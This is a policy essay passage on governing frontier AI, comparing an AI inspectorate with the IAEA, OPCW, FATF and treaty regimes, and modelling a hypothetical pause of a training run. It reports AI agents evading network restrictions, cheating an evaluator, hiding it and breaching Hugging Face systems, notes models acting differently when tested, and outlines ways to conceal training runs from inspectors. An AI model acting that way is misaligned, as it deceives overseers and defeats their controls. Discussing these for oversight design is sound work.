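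The rules would age quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that the computation used to train frontier systems has doubled about every six months. The IAEA plans its programme and budget for two years at a time. At that rate, computation would grow 16-fold over two years, so a threshold that caught only the largest models when officials drafted the budget could catch dozens by the end. Staffing would also lag. The IAEA made 175 appointments to regular professional posts in two years while 249 people left. At that rate of hiring, an AI body would need more than two years to recruit 210 inspectors, even if none resigned.

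### What helps international organisations perform

The political scientist Ranjit Lall compared the performance of about fifty international organisations in "Beyond Institutional Design" (2017). He took his performance scores from evaluations by donor governments, including Britain's and Australia's, and tested whether the better organisations had different rules, partners or tasks. Lall found that governments using organisations to pursue narrow national interests were a bigger obstacle to performance than officials ignoring their mandates, which had been the common fear. Organisations performed better when their staff had real freedom to set priorities and carry them out.

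Formal guarantees of independence did not reliably produce this freedom. It was more common where an organisation had lasting partnerships with charities, companies or other international bodies, and where its work was too technical for governments to supervise closely. Lall also compared the UN's food agencies and found that the World Food Programme, which delivers much of its aid through charities, had more practical independence than the Food and Agriculture Organization and performed better.

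Dan Honig's *Navigation by Judgment* (2018) reached a related result using data on more than 14,000 projects from nine aid agencies. In unpredictable places, projects run by agencies that gave field staff more discretion held up better than projects controlled tightly from headquarters.

Both studies are correlational, and organisations may gain partners and freedom because they perform well, rather than the reverse. Most of the organisations studied distribute aid, which governments usually welcome, whereas an AI inspectorate would report findings that some governments dislike. The research still gives a reason to connect the body with national testing institutes and universities from the start. If the host in the test case tried to suppress a finding, laboratories in several countries could confirm it. Technical complexity is less likely to help a body that knows less than the developer.

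### When members do not pay

In June 2026 the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the agency's board that it could fund operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members had not paid their contributions for the year, according to EEAS's *EU Statement Any other business Financial situation of the IAEA* (2026). Members still owed €124.2 million for 2025, nearly a third of that year's assessment, according to EEAS's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2*. The United States and China together provide 45 per cent of the agency's budget, and The Korea Times reports that both have increasingly paid late.

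The IAEA's budget was tight even before the payments stopped arriving. Members had rejected a 3.8 per cent annual adjustment for inflation and kept the budget at its 2025 level. Of the €224 million that the agency planned to spend on verification in 2026, about €51 million depended on voluntary contributions.

Political support does not guarantee payment. In October, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) described US limits on funding for two leading nonproliferation agencies, although the State Department had said both directly advanced US national security.

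The UN has the same problem on a larger scale. By the end of 2025 its members owed a record $1.57 billion to the regular budget, even though more than 150 of them had paid in full, according to Macao News' *The UN is on the verge of financial collapse*. UN rules made this worse by requiring it to refund unspent money, including money it had never received. IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts* reports that the budget abolished 2,900 posts. The UN started the year with no cash reserves, and by the end of April unpaid contributions to the regular budget had reached $2.8 billion, according to the Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls*.

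The General Assembly changed the funding procedure, but officials still feared in July that the UN would run out of money by the end of August (Louis, 2026, *UN risks going broke by August end*). Late that month the United States was preparing to pay $725 million, less than a fifth of the more than $4 billion the UN said it owed (TASS, *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*, citing Reuters). The US government says it owes much less.

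An AI body funded by contributions in proportion to national income would depend on the two countries that host most of the leading developers. Either country could weaken the body by paying late, without openly breaking any inspection rule. The founders could require members to pay a year in advance and let the body keep unspent money as a reserve.

The authority could also charge fees, as the World Intellectual Property Organization does, which gets most of its income from people who apply for patents and trademarks. If 20 frontier training runs a year shared the €130 million cost of the 60-site inspectorate, each would pay €6.5 million. The run in the test case would cost about $1.4 billion in chip rental, so the fee would add roughly half of one per cent. But a body funded by fees from training runs would lose income whenever it stopped one. An annual charge on registered chips would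 avoid this conflict of interest, although the host governments would still have to make their companies pay.

### Using AI systems to do the work

AI systems could do some of the administrative work, so the body would need fewer staff. The IAEA's safeguards department has an initiative called SGAi to find uses for AI that would make verification more efficient. But the department relies heavily on voluntary contributions for new capabilities, according to the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026). An AI body could use such systems to compare chip registers with electricity records, sort incident reports, translate documents and choose which sites to inspect first. They could also repeat a developer's tests much faster than a human team could.

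In the test case, independent testers took two weeks to repeat the experiment. If AI tools cut that to four days, the order to stop would arrive on day 69 instead of day 79, and training would use 10^26 fewer FLOP. The governments would still need a week to meet, and might want longer if they did not trust an automated test.

Administrative law, which governs how public agencies use their powers, offers some guidance on what to delegate. Legislatures and courts have long had to supervise agencies that know more than they do and may drift from their original purpose. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, applies the lessons of US law to AI systems that help with governance:

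- A grant of power should be limited and include a clear principle to guide its use.
- The decision-maker must consider the evidence and give its actual reasons, since a plausible justification invented later does not count.
- People whom a new rule affects should have a chance to comment before it takes effect.
- A court can check whether the agency followed these steps even if the judges cannot assess the technical result.

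An international body would not be subject to US administrative law, so the founders would have to write similar duties into its rules. Caputo suggests that an AI system could research and propose the threshold at which a model needs full testing, while an accountable person accepts or rejects the proposal. That would help with rules that go out of date within months. He is more cautious about critical risk thresholds, which he thinks may need human design or close human oversight. By the same reasoning, an AI system could prepare the evidence that a model had crossed a danger threshold, but people should make the finding and decide whether to order a pause.

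The duty to give actual reasons is the hardest to apply. A language model can produce a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. Caputo hopes research into the inner workings of AI systems could eventually reveal more about a system's reasons than people can learn about an official's. Until those methods are reliable, the body would need conclusions that someone can reproduce from the original records. Human approval also means little if one official must sign hundreds of automated findings a day, so the body would save fewer staff than the speed of the tools suggests.

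The most capable tools would often come from the companies that the body supervises. Inspectors could expose confidential evidence about one developer by putting it into a competitor's system, or show a company where an investigation into it is heading. A company's model might also be poor at spotting weaknesses in a closely related model, because both could share flaws. The body could compare results from several developers' models, but it would still have to check whether those models shared training data or methods.

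The body could also lose access to outside AI models when it needed them most. An international secretariat would have lost Fable 5 along with everyone else under the order in June. A host government that wanted a training run to continue could use a similar order against the inspectors. Running open-weight models on the body's own computers would protect it from that, even if those models were somewhat less capable. Its staff would also need to practise the whole pause procedure without any outside AI service.

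## Giving the body advisory powers

A body that only gives advice needs no inspectors, and a few dozen experts with a small secretariat could start work within months. Their advice can change what governments and companies do if someone with power of their own acts on it.

Courts sometimes use an advisory body's findings to set a binding requirement. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reported that, in its strictest set of scenarios, developed countries would cut their emissions to 25 to 40 per cent below 1990 levels by 2020. Urgenda, a Dutch environmental group, sued its government for planning to do less. In December 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld an order to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent. The court based the legal duty on the European Convention on Human Rights and relied on the IPCC's findings for the number.

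Public comparison can also embarrass a government into acting. In 2001 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published its first PISA tests of 15-year-olds, and Germany scored below average. The OECD could not order reforms, but within about three years the German states had agreed on national education standards and the federal government had offered €4 billion for all-day schools. An AI body could similarly publish a table showing which developers allow outside testers and how quickly each reports incidents.

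A deadline makes advice harder to ignore. Members of the International Labour Organization must put its recommendations before their parliament, or whichever authority can act on them, normally within a year, but members remain free to reject the recommendations. The founders of an AI body could give a host government 72 hours to respond publicly to a warning. This would require a treaty clause, so the body would have a little treaty-based power alongside its advisory role.

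National regulators can also agree in advance to treat advice as grounds for using their powers. Under the EU's AI Act, a panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" about a general-purpose model that it suspects of posing a serious risk. The European Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and ultimately restrict it on the European market. If other countries' laws gave an international panel's findings a similar role, governments without any leading developer could at least control what foreign developers sold to their citizens.

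### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The UN already has an advisory body for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly created it without a vote in August 2025 through the resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They write a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report on existing research each year, and shorter briefs when they think them necessary. The panel's remit excludes military AI.

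The General Assembly had confirmed the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by February 2026. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The panel (2026) released a preliminary report on 1 July and plans its first comprehensive one for 2027. Ressa said the members had included only findings with broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). They still warned that nobody could guarantee control of the most advanced systems.

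The panel's first brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, came out on 21 September, the day of the Call for Control. It covered incidents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, involving AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. Between May and July, agents in the company's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also broke into parts of the systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. No human directed the individual steps. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*.

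The panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer dependably steer, limit or halt an AI system that acts on its own. It did not estimate how likely a severe case was, but concluded that stopping these agents did not prove that people could stop more capable ones. It reviewed safety methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options but did not recommend any of them.

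The panel was less restrained in its publicity. In the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), it announced that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and one member said that people needed to develop new safeguards. News agencies then reported a call for stronger safeguards. Scientists who describe a danger vividly enough are in effect giving advice, and a government that dislikes the advice could complain that they have exceeded their mandate.

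The same resolution set up the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies and other interested groups that can last up to two days. The United Nations scheduled the first for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva. Participants can hear the panel's findings, compare national policies and argue, but they cannot adopt rules. The formal result is a summary by the two co-chairs.

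The second Dialogue, in New York in 2027, has a slightly stronger mandate. Its co-chairs will consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These will contribute to a review of the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital policy. During that review, the General Assembly may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

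### A faster climate panel, with less government backing

The AI panel aims to do for AI what the IPCC does for climate change, according to AFP's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026), but the two work quite differently.

| | Climate panel | AI panel |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Hundreds of volunteers for each major report, mostly nominated by governments | 40 members, appointed by the General Assembly from the Secretary-General's list |
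| Government approval | Line by line, for the summary | None |
| Speed | Under two years for the first report; about eight years for the latest full cycle | Ten months from the founding resolution to the preliminary report; about two months for the September brief |

Line-by-line approval is slow, and governments use it to remove material they dislike. In Berlin in 2014, they cut an IPCC summary's figures that grouped countries' emissions by income. But a government that has approved every sentence cannot easily dismiss the result. The AI panel can publish without government approval, so a hostile government can dismiss its findings as the opinion of 40 people. Governments still have some indirect influence over the panel because they appoint its members and can end its mandate.

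The faster method is better for frontier AI, because many generations of models would be released during an eight-year cycle. The General Assembly could still follow the IPCC in asking governments to approve a short summary of the annual report. The panel would remain free to publish urgent briefs without that approval, so disputes over the summary would not delay a warning.

### The Paris Call and China's organisation

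France, five other countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

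The Paris Call is not binding, but it is useful that companies signed it, because they own the models that outsiders want to test. They promise to allow testing "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide when testing is appropriate. A published list of the tests each signatory had allowed or refused would give the promise more force.

The treaty founding China's World AI Cooperation Organization makes it an independent intergovernmental organisation, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* reports that 29 states, including Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Cuba, signed it in Shanghai on 16 July. By November the Chinese foreign ministry counted 38 founding members and said that China had been the first to ratify, according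 to Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026).

The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Vesti.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ* reported that Russia's government accepted it on 18 November. It is unclear whether a third state has followed. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date the agreement enters into force, but also as the date of the Russian decree accepting it.

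The international lawyer Magliveras (2026) goes through the agreement article by article. The organisation's tasks, which cover only civilian AI, include matching members that need AI with members that can supply it, building skills, and coordinating national strategies, rules and technical standards. None of the listed tasks involves inspecting a data centre, testing a model or receiving incident reports. A council in which every member has one vote decides by consensus or, if that fails, by two-thirds of those present and voting. Members must pay annual contributions.

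Magliveras thinks the organisation could nevertheless produce legally binding principles without another treaty. That seems doubtful after the World Health Organization's defeat in the nuclear weapons case, because a power to "align and coordinate" rules is a weak basis for imposing them. A member that objected could not easily test whether the organisation has this power, because the agreement provides for consultations over disputes but not compulsory arbitration, according to Sytnik in *Интеллектуальное большинство*. The agreement also creates no permanent body of independent scientists. So although states founded the organisation by treaty, its power over AI development is mostly advisory.

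Even a body with so little power can become part of a rivalry. No G7 or EU country has joined. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, a US-led technology alliance, in June and then became a founder of the Chinese organisation. According to Sytnik, Washington has drafted a warning that countries that join both could lose their place in the alliance.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, is the best evidence that recommendations can have force. Under its 40 recommendations, which are not treaty law, governments should, for example, make banks identify their customers and report suspicious payments. Teams of experts, mostly from other countries, check whether a country has the necessary laws and whether those laws work in practice.

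A country that does badly normally gets about a year to improve. If it does not, the task force can put it on a public "grey list" and agree with its government on a plan to fix the problems. The task force puts the worst cases, including North Korea and Iran, on a separate blacklist and asks other countries to take protective measures against them.

Banks and national regulators then do most of the enforcing. EU banks must examine business involving high-risk countries more closely, and the EU's list of those countries largely follows the task force's. A bank elsewhere may decide a small market is no longer worth the paperwork. The political scientist Julia Morse argued in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2022) that this market pressure explains why listed governments change laws they had previously left alone.

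*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), by International Monetary Fund economists Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold, compares 89 emerging and developing countries between 2000 and 2017. It estimates that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 per cent of GDP.

Matthew Collin and colleagues found a narrower effect in *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), which used records from SWIFT, the network banks use for payment messages. Grey-listed countries received up to 10 per cent fewer payments from abroad, but the number they sent did not change, and the study found little sign of an effect on trade. Neither study can fully separate the effect of listing from the effect of the problems that put a country on the list, since investors may leave a badly run financial system before the task force publishes anything.

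A listing can lead a government to make extensive changes, as it did in South Africa. Parliament amended several laws in December 2022 to try to keep the country off the Financial Action Task Force's grey list, but the task force listed it two months later. The government then completed 22 required actions, including more investigations of serious money laundering, and the country left the list in October 2025.

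The threat worked because South Africa needed foreign banks every day, those banks had legal and commercial reasons to care about the list, and the government knew what it had to do to get off it. Powerful countries have less to fear from being listed. Few banks could stop dealing in dollars, for example, and the task force has never put the United States on either list, even though in 2016 it gave the country its lowest rating for the transparency of company ownership.

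An AI body could publish a similar list of countries whose developers refuse independent testing. Insurers might then charge those developers more, and governments might stop buying their models. A country trying to attract its first frontier data centre would probably take such a list seriously. But according to the UN panel's July report, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent. These are the two countries that matter most, and their position is nearly the opposite of South Africa's because they sell what other countries want to buy.

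### No right to enter the laboratory

Critics of a purely advisory body point out that it cannot enter a laboratory or examine an unreleased model. The UN panel acknowledges the wider problem that safety tools often depend on the limited test data companies disclose, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. The panel's September brief drew on what OpenAI and Hugging Face had made public and on an investigation by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems.

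In that case, a victim outside the company, Hugging Face, could also have spoken up if OpenAI had not. A dangerous test result inside a laboratory has no outside victim to report it. If the developer says nothing, the panel may have no evidence to assess, and the public could easily mistake the panel's silence for reassurance.

Supporters may reply that governments can set up an advisory body quickly and persuade rivals to take part. The UN panel, for example, published its first report ten months after its founding resolution, and its members include scientists from the United States and China. Neither the Paris Call nor the Chinese organisation has brought those two countries together. A treaty with inspection rights would take years to negotiate, and the two countries might never join it.

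This is a good reason to have the panel now, but it does not solve the access problem. Voluntary agreements would help a little. The UK's AI Security Institute already tests unreleased models with the developers' consent, and Guterres has encouraged experts from frontier companies and safety institutes to engage with the panel. But the companies could withdraw their consent at any time, and would be most tempted to when a result was alarming. National law would be more reliable. A regulator with a legal right to test a model could pass its findings to the panel, provided its government had already authorised it to share confidential information.

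### The test case with advisory power

Suppose that, in the test case, a whistleblower tells the UN panel about the pathogen result on day 48 of the 96-day run, the day the company discovers it. The panel's job is to synthesise existing research, and one person's account of an unpublished test hardly counts as that. If the panel decided to investigate anyway, its record suggests it would take longer than the 48 days left in the run. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident in July, and the panel's brief appeared on 21 September, at least 52 days later.

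A body with an emergency procedure could do better. Its experts might question the whistleblower for a week and publish a warning on day 55. Without access to the model, they could say only that a credible source had reported the result and that the company should let someone check it. Other governments could meet at once, and the host would have 72 hours to reply if the founders had set that deadline.

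The warning might stop the company. If European regulators said they would bar the finished model from their market, and large customers said they would not buy it, the directors might decide that another 41 days of computing at $14 million a day was a poor investment. But they could instead decide that a model this capable was worth finishing for customers at home, including the country's armed forces.

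The host government has less reason to give way, because it wants the model in order to stay ahead of a rival and does not depend on foreign sales. On day 58 it replies that it disputes the test and that training will continue. The advisory body can publish the reply and call another meeting, while the model completes its remaining 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP of training.

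## Writing duties into a treaty and checking them

Treaty-based power relies on legally binding promises, whereas a government that ignores an expert panel's warning breaks no law. If a government had promised in a treaty to stop training any model that crossed a danger threshold, continuing would be a breach, and the treaty could let an international body send inspectors to check.

Governments first negotiate a text, then sign and ratify it, which in most democracies requires a vote in parliament. They also have to pass national laws to regulate companies, because the treaty binds only states. Each government then declares what it has that the treaty covers, inspectors check the declaration, and the international authority reports any breach. The early steps alone can take more than a decade.

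| Agreement | Negotiation | Signature to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| IAEA statute | Just under 3 years | 9 months (1956–57) |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | About 3 years | 20 months (1968–70) |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | About 12 years | 4 years and 3 months (1993–97) |
| Additional Protocol between the United States and the IAEA | About 2 years for the model text | 10 years and 7 months (1998–2009) |

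Governments set up the IAEA quickly, but its inspection system took much longer to develop. According to Rockwood's *Legal Framework for IAEA Safeguards* (2013), the agency's board extended its first procedures to larger reactors in 1964 and to fuel fabrication plants in 1968. Fifteen years after its founding, the IAEA published standard terms for safeguards on all of a country's peaceful nuclear material in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972). Iran's agreement with the IAEA on those terms took effect in May 1974.

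Much of this delay was political, because no global treaty obliged states to accept safeguards until 1970. The founders of an AI body could save time by negotiating the inspection procedures along with the treaty. States negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention this way, and inspections began within months of its taking effect, but the negotiations took about 12 years.

The founders must also decide which countries have to ratify the treaty before it takes effect. The IAEA's statute needed ratification by 18 countries, including at least three of Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests requires ratification by all 44 countries on a list, and it has still not taken effect. An AI treaty that could take effect without the United States and China might bind only countries with no frontier developer, but requiring both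 would let either of them block it.

National legislation can be the slowest step. The United States signed its Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access, in 1998, but Congress did not pass the necessary law until 2006. Under that law, government staff must accompany inspectors at all times, and nationals of countries that Washington lists as sponsors of terrorism may not inspect, according to the U.S. Code's *IAEA inspections and visits*. Another section of the U.S. Code bars inspectors from research data unless the Protocol requires access. This exclusion does little harm at a uranium plant, but an AI company's research data would include the test results that inspectors most needed to see, so an AI treaty would have to require access to those results explicitly.

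### What nuclear inspectors may do

On paper, the IAEA's inspectors have had sweeping rights since 1957. Article XII of the statute gives them "access at all times to all places and data" that they need, and to anyone whose job involves the materials under safeguards. They report any breach to the director general, who passes the report to the board. The board calls on the state to remedy the breach and informs all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly.

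Rockwood explains that a state accepts inspections by signing a separate safeguards agreement with the IAEA, not just by joining the agency. Early agreements often covered only a particular reactor or shipment of fuel. The Non-Proliferation Treaty changed this by requiring every party without nuclear weapons to accept a comprehensive agreement. Under such an agreement, the state reports all its nuclear material and gives the agency the designs of its facilities, and inspectors check both. This covers much more than the early agreements did, but it gives inspectors less access at each site, because routine inspectors may go only to agreed "strategic points".

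The discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991 showed how much a government could hide outside those points. In February 1992, the board confirmed that inspectors should check whether a declaration was complete as well as correct. The agency's staff then divided their proposed improvements into measures they could already take, such as collecting environmental samples during inspections, and those that needed new consent from states. The second group became the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it must provide information about everything from uranium mines to nuclear waste, including related research, and admit inspectors to any building on a nuclear site at short notice.

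When a state's information and routine visits are not enough for the IAEA to do its job, it can request a special inspection and ask to see additional places. The state is supposed to agree. If it does not, the board can declare access essential and urgent, and the state must then comply even while it disputes what the agreement means. In February 1993, the IAEA asked for a special inspection of two sites in North Korea, which refused. Domestic rules can also leave the host some control. In the United States, inspectors get access to additional places when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission finds it necessary after an IAEA request.

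The board of the International Atomic Energy Agency can report a state if the agency is unable to verify that no nuclear material was diverted to a bomb. It does not need to prove diversion, so a government gains less by refusing access. Inspectors still cannot force their way in. In June 2026 an interim peace accord between the United States and Iran restored inspectors' access to the country, but Iran indicated that key sites would stay closed until a final deal, according to Reuters' *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says* (2026).

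Two exceptions in the nuclear system would seriously weaken an AI treaty that copied them. The five recognised nuclear powers choose which facilities to offer for inspection and can later withdraw them. The United States and China would be the obvious candidates for similar treatment, which would leave most frontier developers uninspected. States without nuclear weapons may also remove nuclear material from safeguards for military uses other than explosives, chiefly submarine reactors. Under an equivalent AI clause, a host state could avoid inspection by moving a training run to its defence ministry.

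### Challenge inspections for chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives members a stronger remedy when they suspect a violation. Any member can demand an inspection of any place in another member's territory, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote within 12 hours to reject the request as frivolous or abusive. The accused government may get as little as 12 hours' notice before the team lands. It must let inspectors into the site within 108 hours of their arrival in the country, and they then have up to 84 hours to inspect it.

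No government appears to have requested such an inspection in the 29 years since the convention took effect. A government that accuses another may have to reveal its intelligence, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing. The accused government can retaliate by demanding an inspection of the accuser. Governments can also ask for an explanation first, which is less dramatic. A first request will also look more hostile the longer the procedure goes unused.

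Syria was probably the best occasion for a challenge inspection. In April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack in the town of Douma. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have demanded an inspection instead and that one of their targets was a questionable choice. An inspection could have produced evidence about the sites, though it would not have punished anyone for the attack.

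Syria also shows the risk of relying on declarations. It joined the convention and declared its stockpile in 2013. The OPCW (2026), the organisation that applies the convention, reports that in January 2026 inspectors were still visiting a military base to examine undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons. By then the government that made the declaration had fallen, and its successor was cooperating.

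An AI treaty could make short-notice visits less awkward by making them routine. Under the New START treaty on nuclear weapons, the United States and Russia could each carry out up to 18 inspections a year without accusing the other of anything. Drafters would also need different rules for what inspectors can see on site. At a chemical plant, the host may protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment and logging off computers, but an inspector would learn very little in a data centre if its computers were logged off.

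### What inspectors could check in a data centre

Frontier training leaves plenty of physical evidence. If each chip in the test case draws 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, all 300,000 need about 420 megawatts, roughly as much as 350,000 American homes use. A government could not easily hide a load that size from satellites or foreign intelligence agencies.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides inspectors' work between declared and undeclared computing. For declared computing, inspectors need to establish that the developer produced the model as it described, and that the model, data and code have the properties the rules require. To detect undeclared computing, they need to account for all use of known data centres and look for hidden ones.

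The same study describes six ways to gather the evidence. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence. In principle, each could verify compliance without the others, so a state that cheated would have to defeat all six. But Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until researchers have made much more progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

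Checking a known data centre would resemble the bookkeeping that the IAEA does for plutonium:

unexplained computation = what the chips could have done − what the developer declared

Inspectors can use power readings to estimate how much computation the chips did, and the developer's records should add up to the same figure. But if measurement error limits the estimate to within 5 per cent, a run of 10^27 FLOP could conceal another of 5 × 10^25, which is five times the EU's threshold. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem. At a plant that handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year, an error of 1 per cent is 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats eight kilograms as enough for a bomb.

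Hidden clusters are harder to find, because chips do not give off radiation that border guards could detect. *The Open-Weight Paradox* describes a network that used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million of advanced Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,300 chips. They would draw only about 7 megawatts. At the speed assumed in the test case, they would need 18 months to perform 10^26 FLOP but less than two months to perform 10^25. Inspectors could therefore be fairly confident of catching a secret frontier run, but much less confident of catching a smaller run that better methods had made dangerous.

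A developer could also hide a training run by splitting it into smaller jobs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a calculation that someone could have disguised the training of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 FLOP each. If those jobs had been spread across several cloud companies, none would have had reason to report them unless the companies shared records. The paper also suggests that a realistic standard for chips is that tampering leaves traces an inspector can find later, as a broken seal does on a nuclear container, even if the chips are not tamper-proof.

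None of this would show inspectors what a model can do. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, considers this the main flaw in proposals for an IAEA for AI. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure uranium enrichment without having to be as clever as the people who built the plant. AI testers can show that a model has a dangerous capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. Some models also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

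Rost's objection is decisive against a treaty under which inspectors certify models as safe. It is weaker against one that requires action once a test demonstrates that a model can do something dangerous, because others can repeat the demonstration. The parties would still have to agree on what the result means, since a model that answers biology questions well may be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Luca Righetti, an AI policy researcher, has proposed more convincing tests, such as a randomised trial with non-experts, but a good trial could take longer than the rest of the training run.

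The treaty could also put the burden of proof on the developer. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil argue that companies should have to provide positive evidence of safety, as they do in other dangerous industries. They admit that no developer can yet fully explain how its models reach their conclusions, so a strict version of this rule would in practice be a ban. Baker and colleagues caution that a technical rule may fail to prevent the harm it was written for, even if inspectors establish beyond doubt that a developer followed it.

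### The Conditional AI Safety Treaty

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed the treaty proposals made since 2023 and drafted the outline of their own. They call it conditional because training above a compute threshold could continue only if it passed certain checks. It would cover military as well as civilian models, and they think it could work only with the United States and China as members. Its main provisions are:

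- National AI safety institutes would set the compute threshold and revise it.
- An institute or another public body would test each model above the threshold at intervals during training, with access to its inner workings.
- Accredited private auditors would check the developer's security and risk management.
- Cloud companies would identify their customers and report how much computation each one used.
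- Governments would track chip sales, monitor data centres from a distance and allow inspections on site, possibly by an international institution.

If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, member states would have to ensure that development paused. The proposal's summary gives the network of institutes "authority to pause development", but the detailed provisions make states ultimately responsible for enforcement, so the network would have only treaty-based power.

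The arrangement depends heavily on which institute does the testing. Scholefield and colleagues note that security rules may let institutes examine the most sensitive parts of a model only if it was developed in their own country, so institutes would need to recognise each other's results. In the test case, the examiner would then work for the government that wants to continue. A joint team with testers from at least two other members would be more credible, but the host would have to show its most valuable technology to foreigners.

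The threshold is also difficult to choose. The proposals in the review put it anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a 10,000-fold range, and the run in the test case is a hundred times larger than the highest figure. Most proposals therefore include regular revision, in one case at a yearly meeting of the members in Geneva. A treaty that needed fresh ratification for each revision would soon be out of date.

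### The Council of Europe's convention

One binding AI treaty exists. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union were among the first to sign, but China took no part in the negotiations. Parties promise to keep the use of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must provide remedies for people whose rights AI systems violate, and assess whether any uses call for a moratorium or a ban.

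The convention would be of almost no help in the test case. It does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also excludes research and development on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights, so an unfinished model would normally fall outside it. Governments apply it directly to public bodies but can choose other ways of dealing with private companies. The convention has no inspectors, so members report on their own progress to a conference of the parties, and each sets up its own domestic oversight.

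These limits made the convention easier to sign, and they suit its purpose of protecting people from the use of AI by courts, police forces and employers. Governments can also add to a framework convention over time. They agreed on general aims for the climate in 1992 and added binding emission targets for rich countries in the Kyoto Protocol five years later. But a protocol on frontier training would extend this convention into national security, which its drafters deliberately excluded.

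### Whether treaties change what states do

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, is the broadest study of this question. It collected 224 studies of treaties' effects and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects, but treaties on human rights, the environment, security, humanitarian matters and the sea mostly did not. Of the design features that negotiators can choose, only enforcement mechanisms showed any potential to make these less successful treaties work better.

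The finding has limits. The studies measured very different things, from tariffs to torture, and their average may not describe any actual treaty. States also choose which treaties to sign, so a government that already planned to cut pollution may join a treaty that then appears to have no effect. A treaty can also influence countries that never joined, which makes comparing members with outsiders misleading. Finally, the researchers cannot easily separate the effects of enforcement from those of subject matter. A country that raises tariffs illegally harms identifiable trading partners, who can raise theirs in return, but nobody can retaliate in kind against a government that tortures its own citizens.

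The trade result has nevertheless influenced AI proposals. Scholefield and colleagues point to a scheme by Robert Trager and others under which an international organisation would certify countries that meet its standards, and certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. This would make a security treaty partly a trade treaty. The restrictions would work best against countries that need foreign customers.

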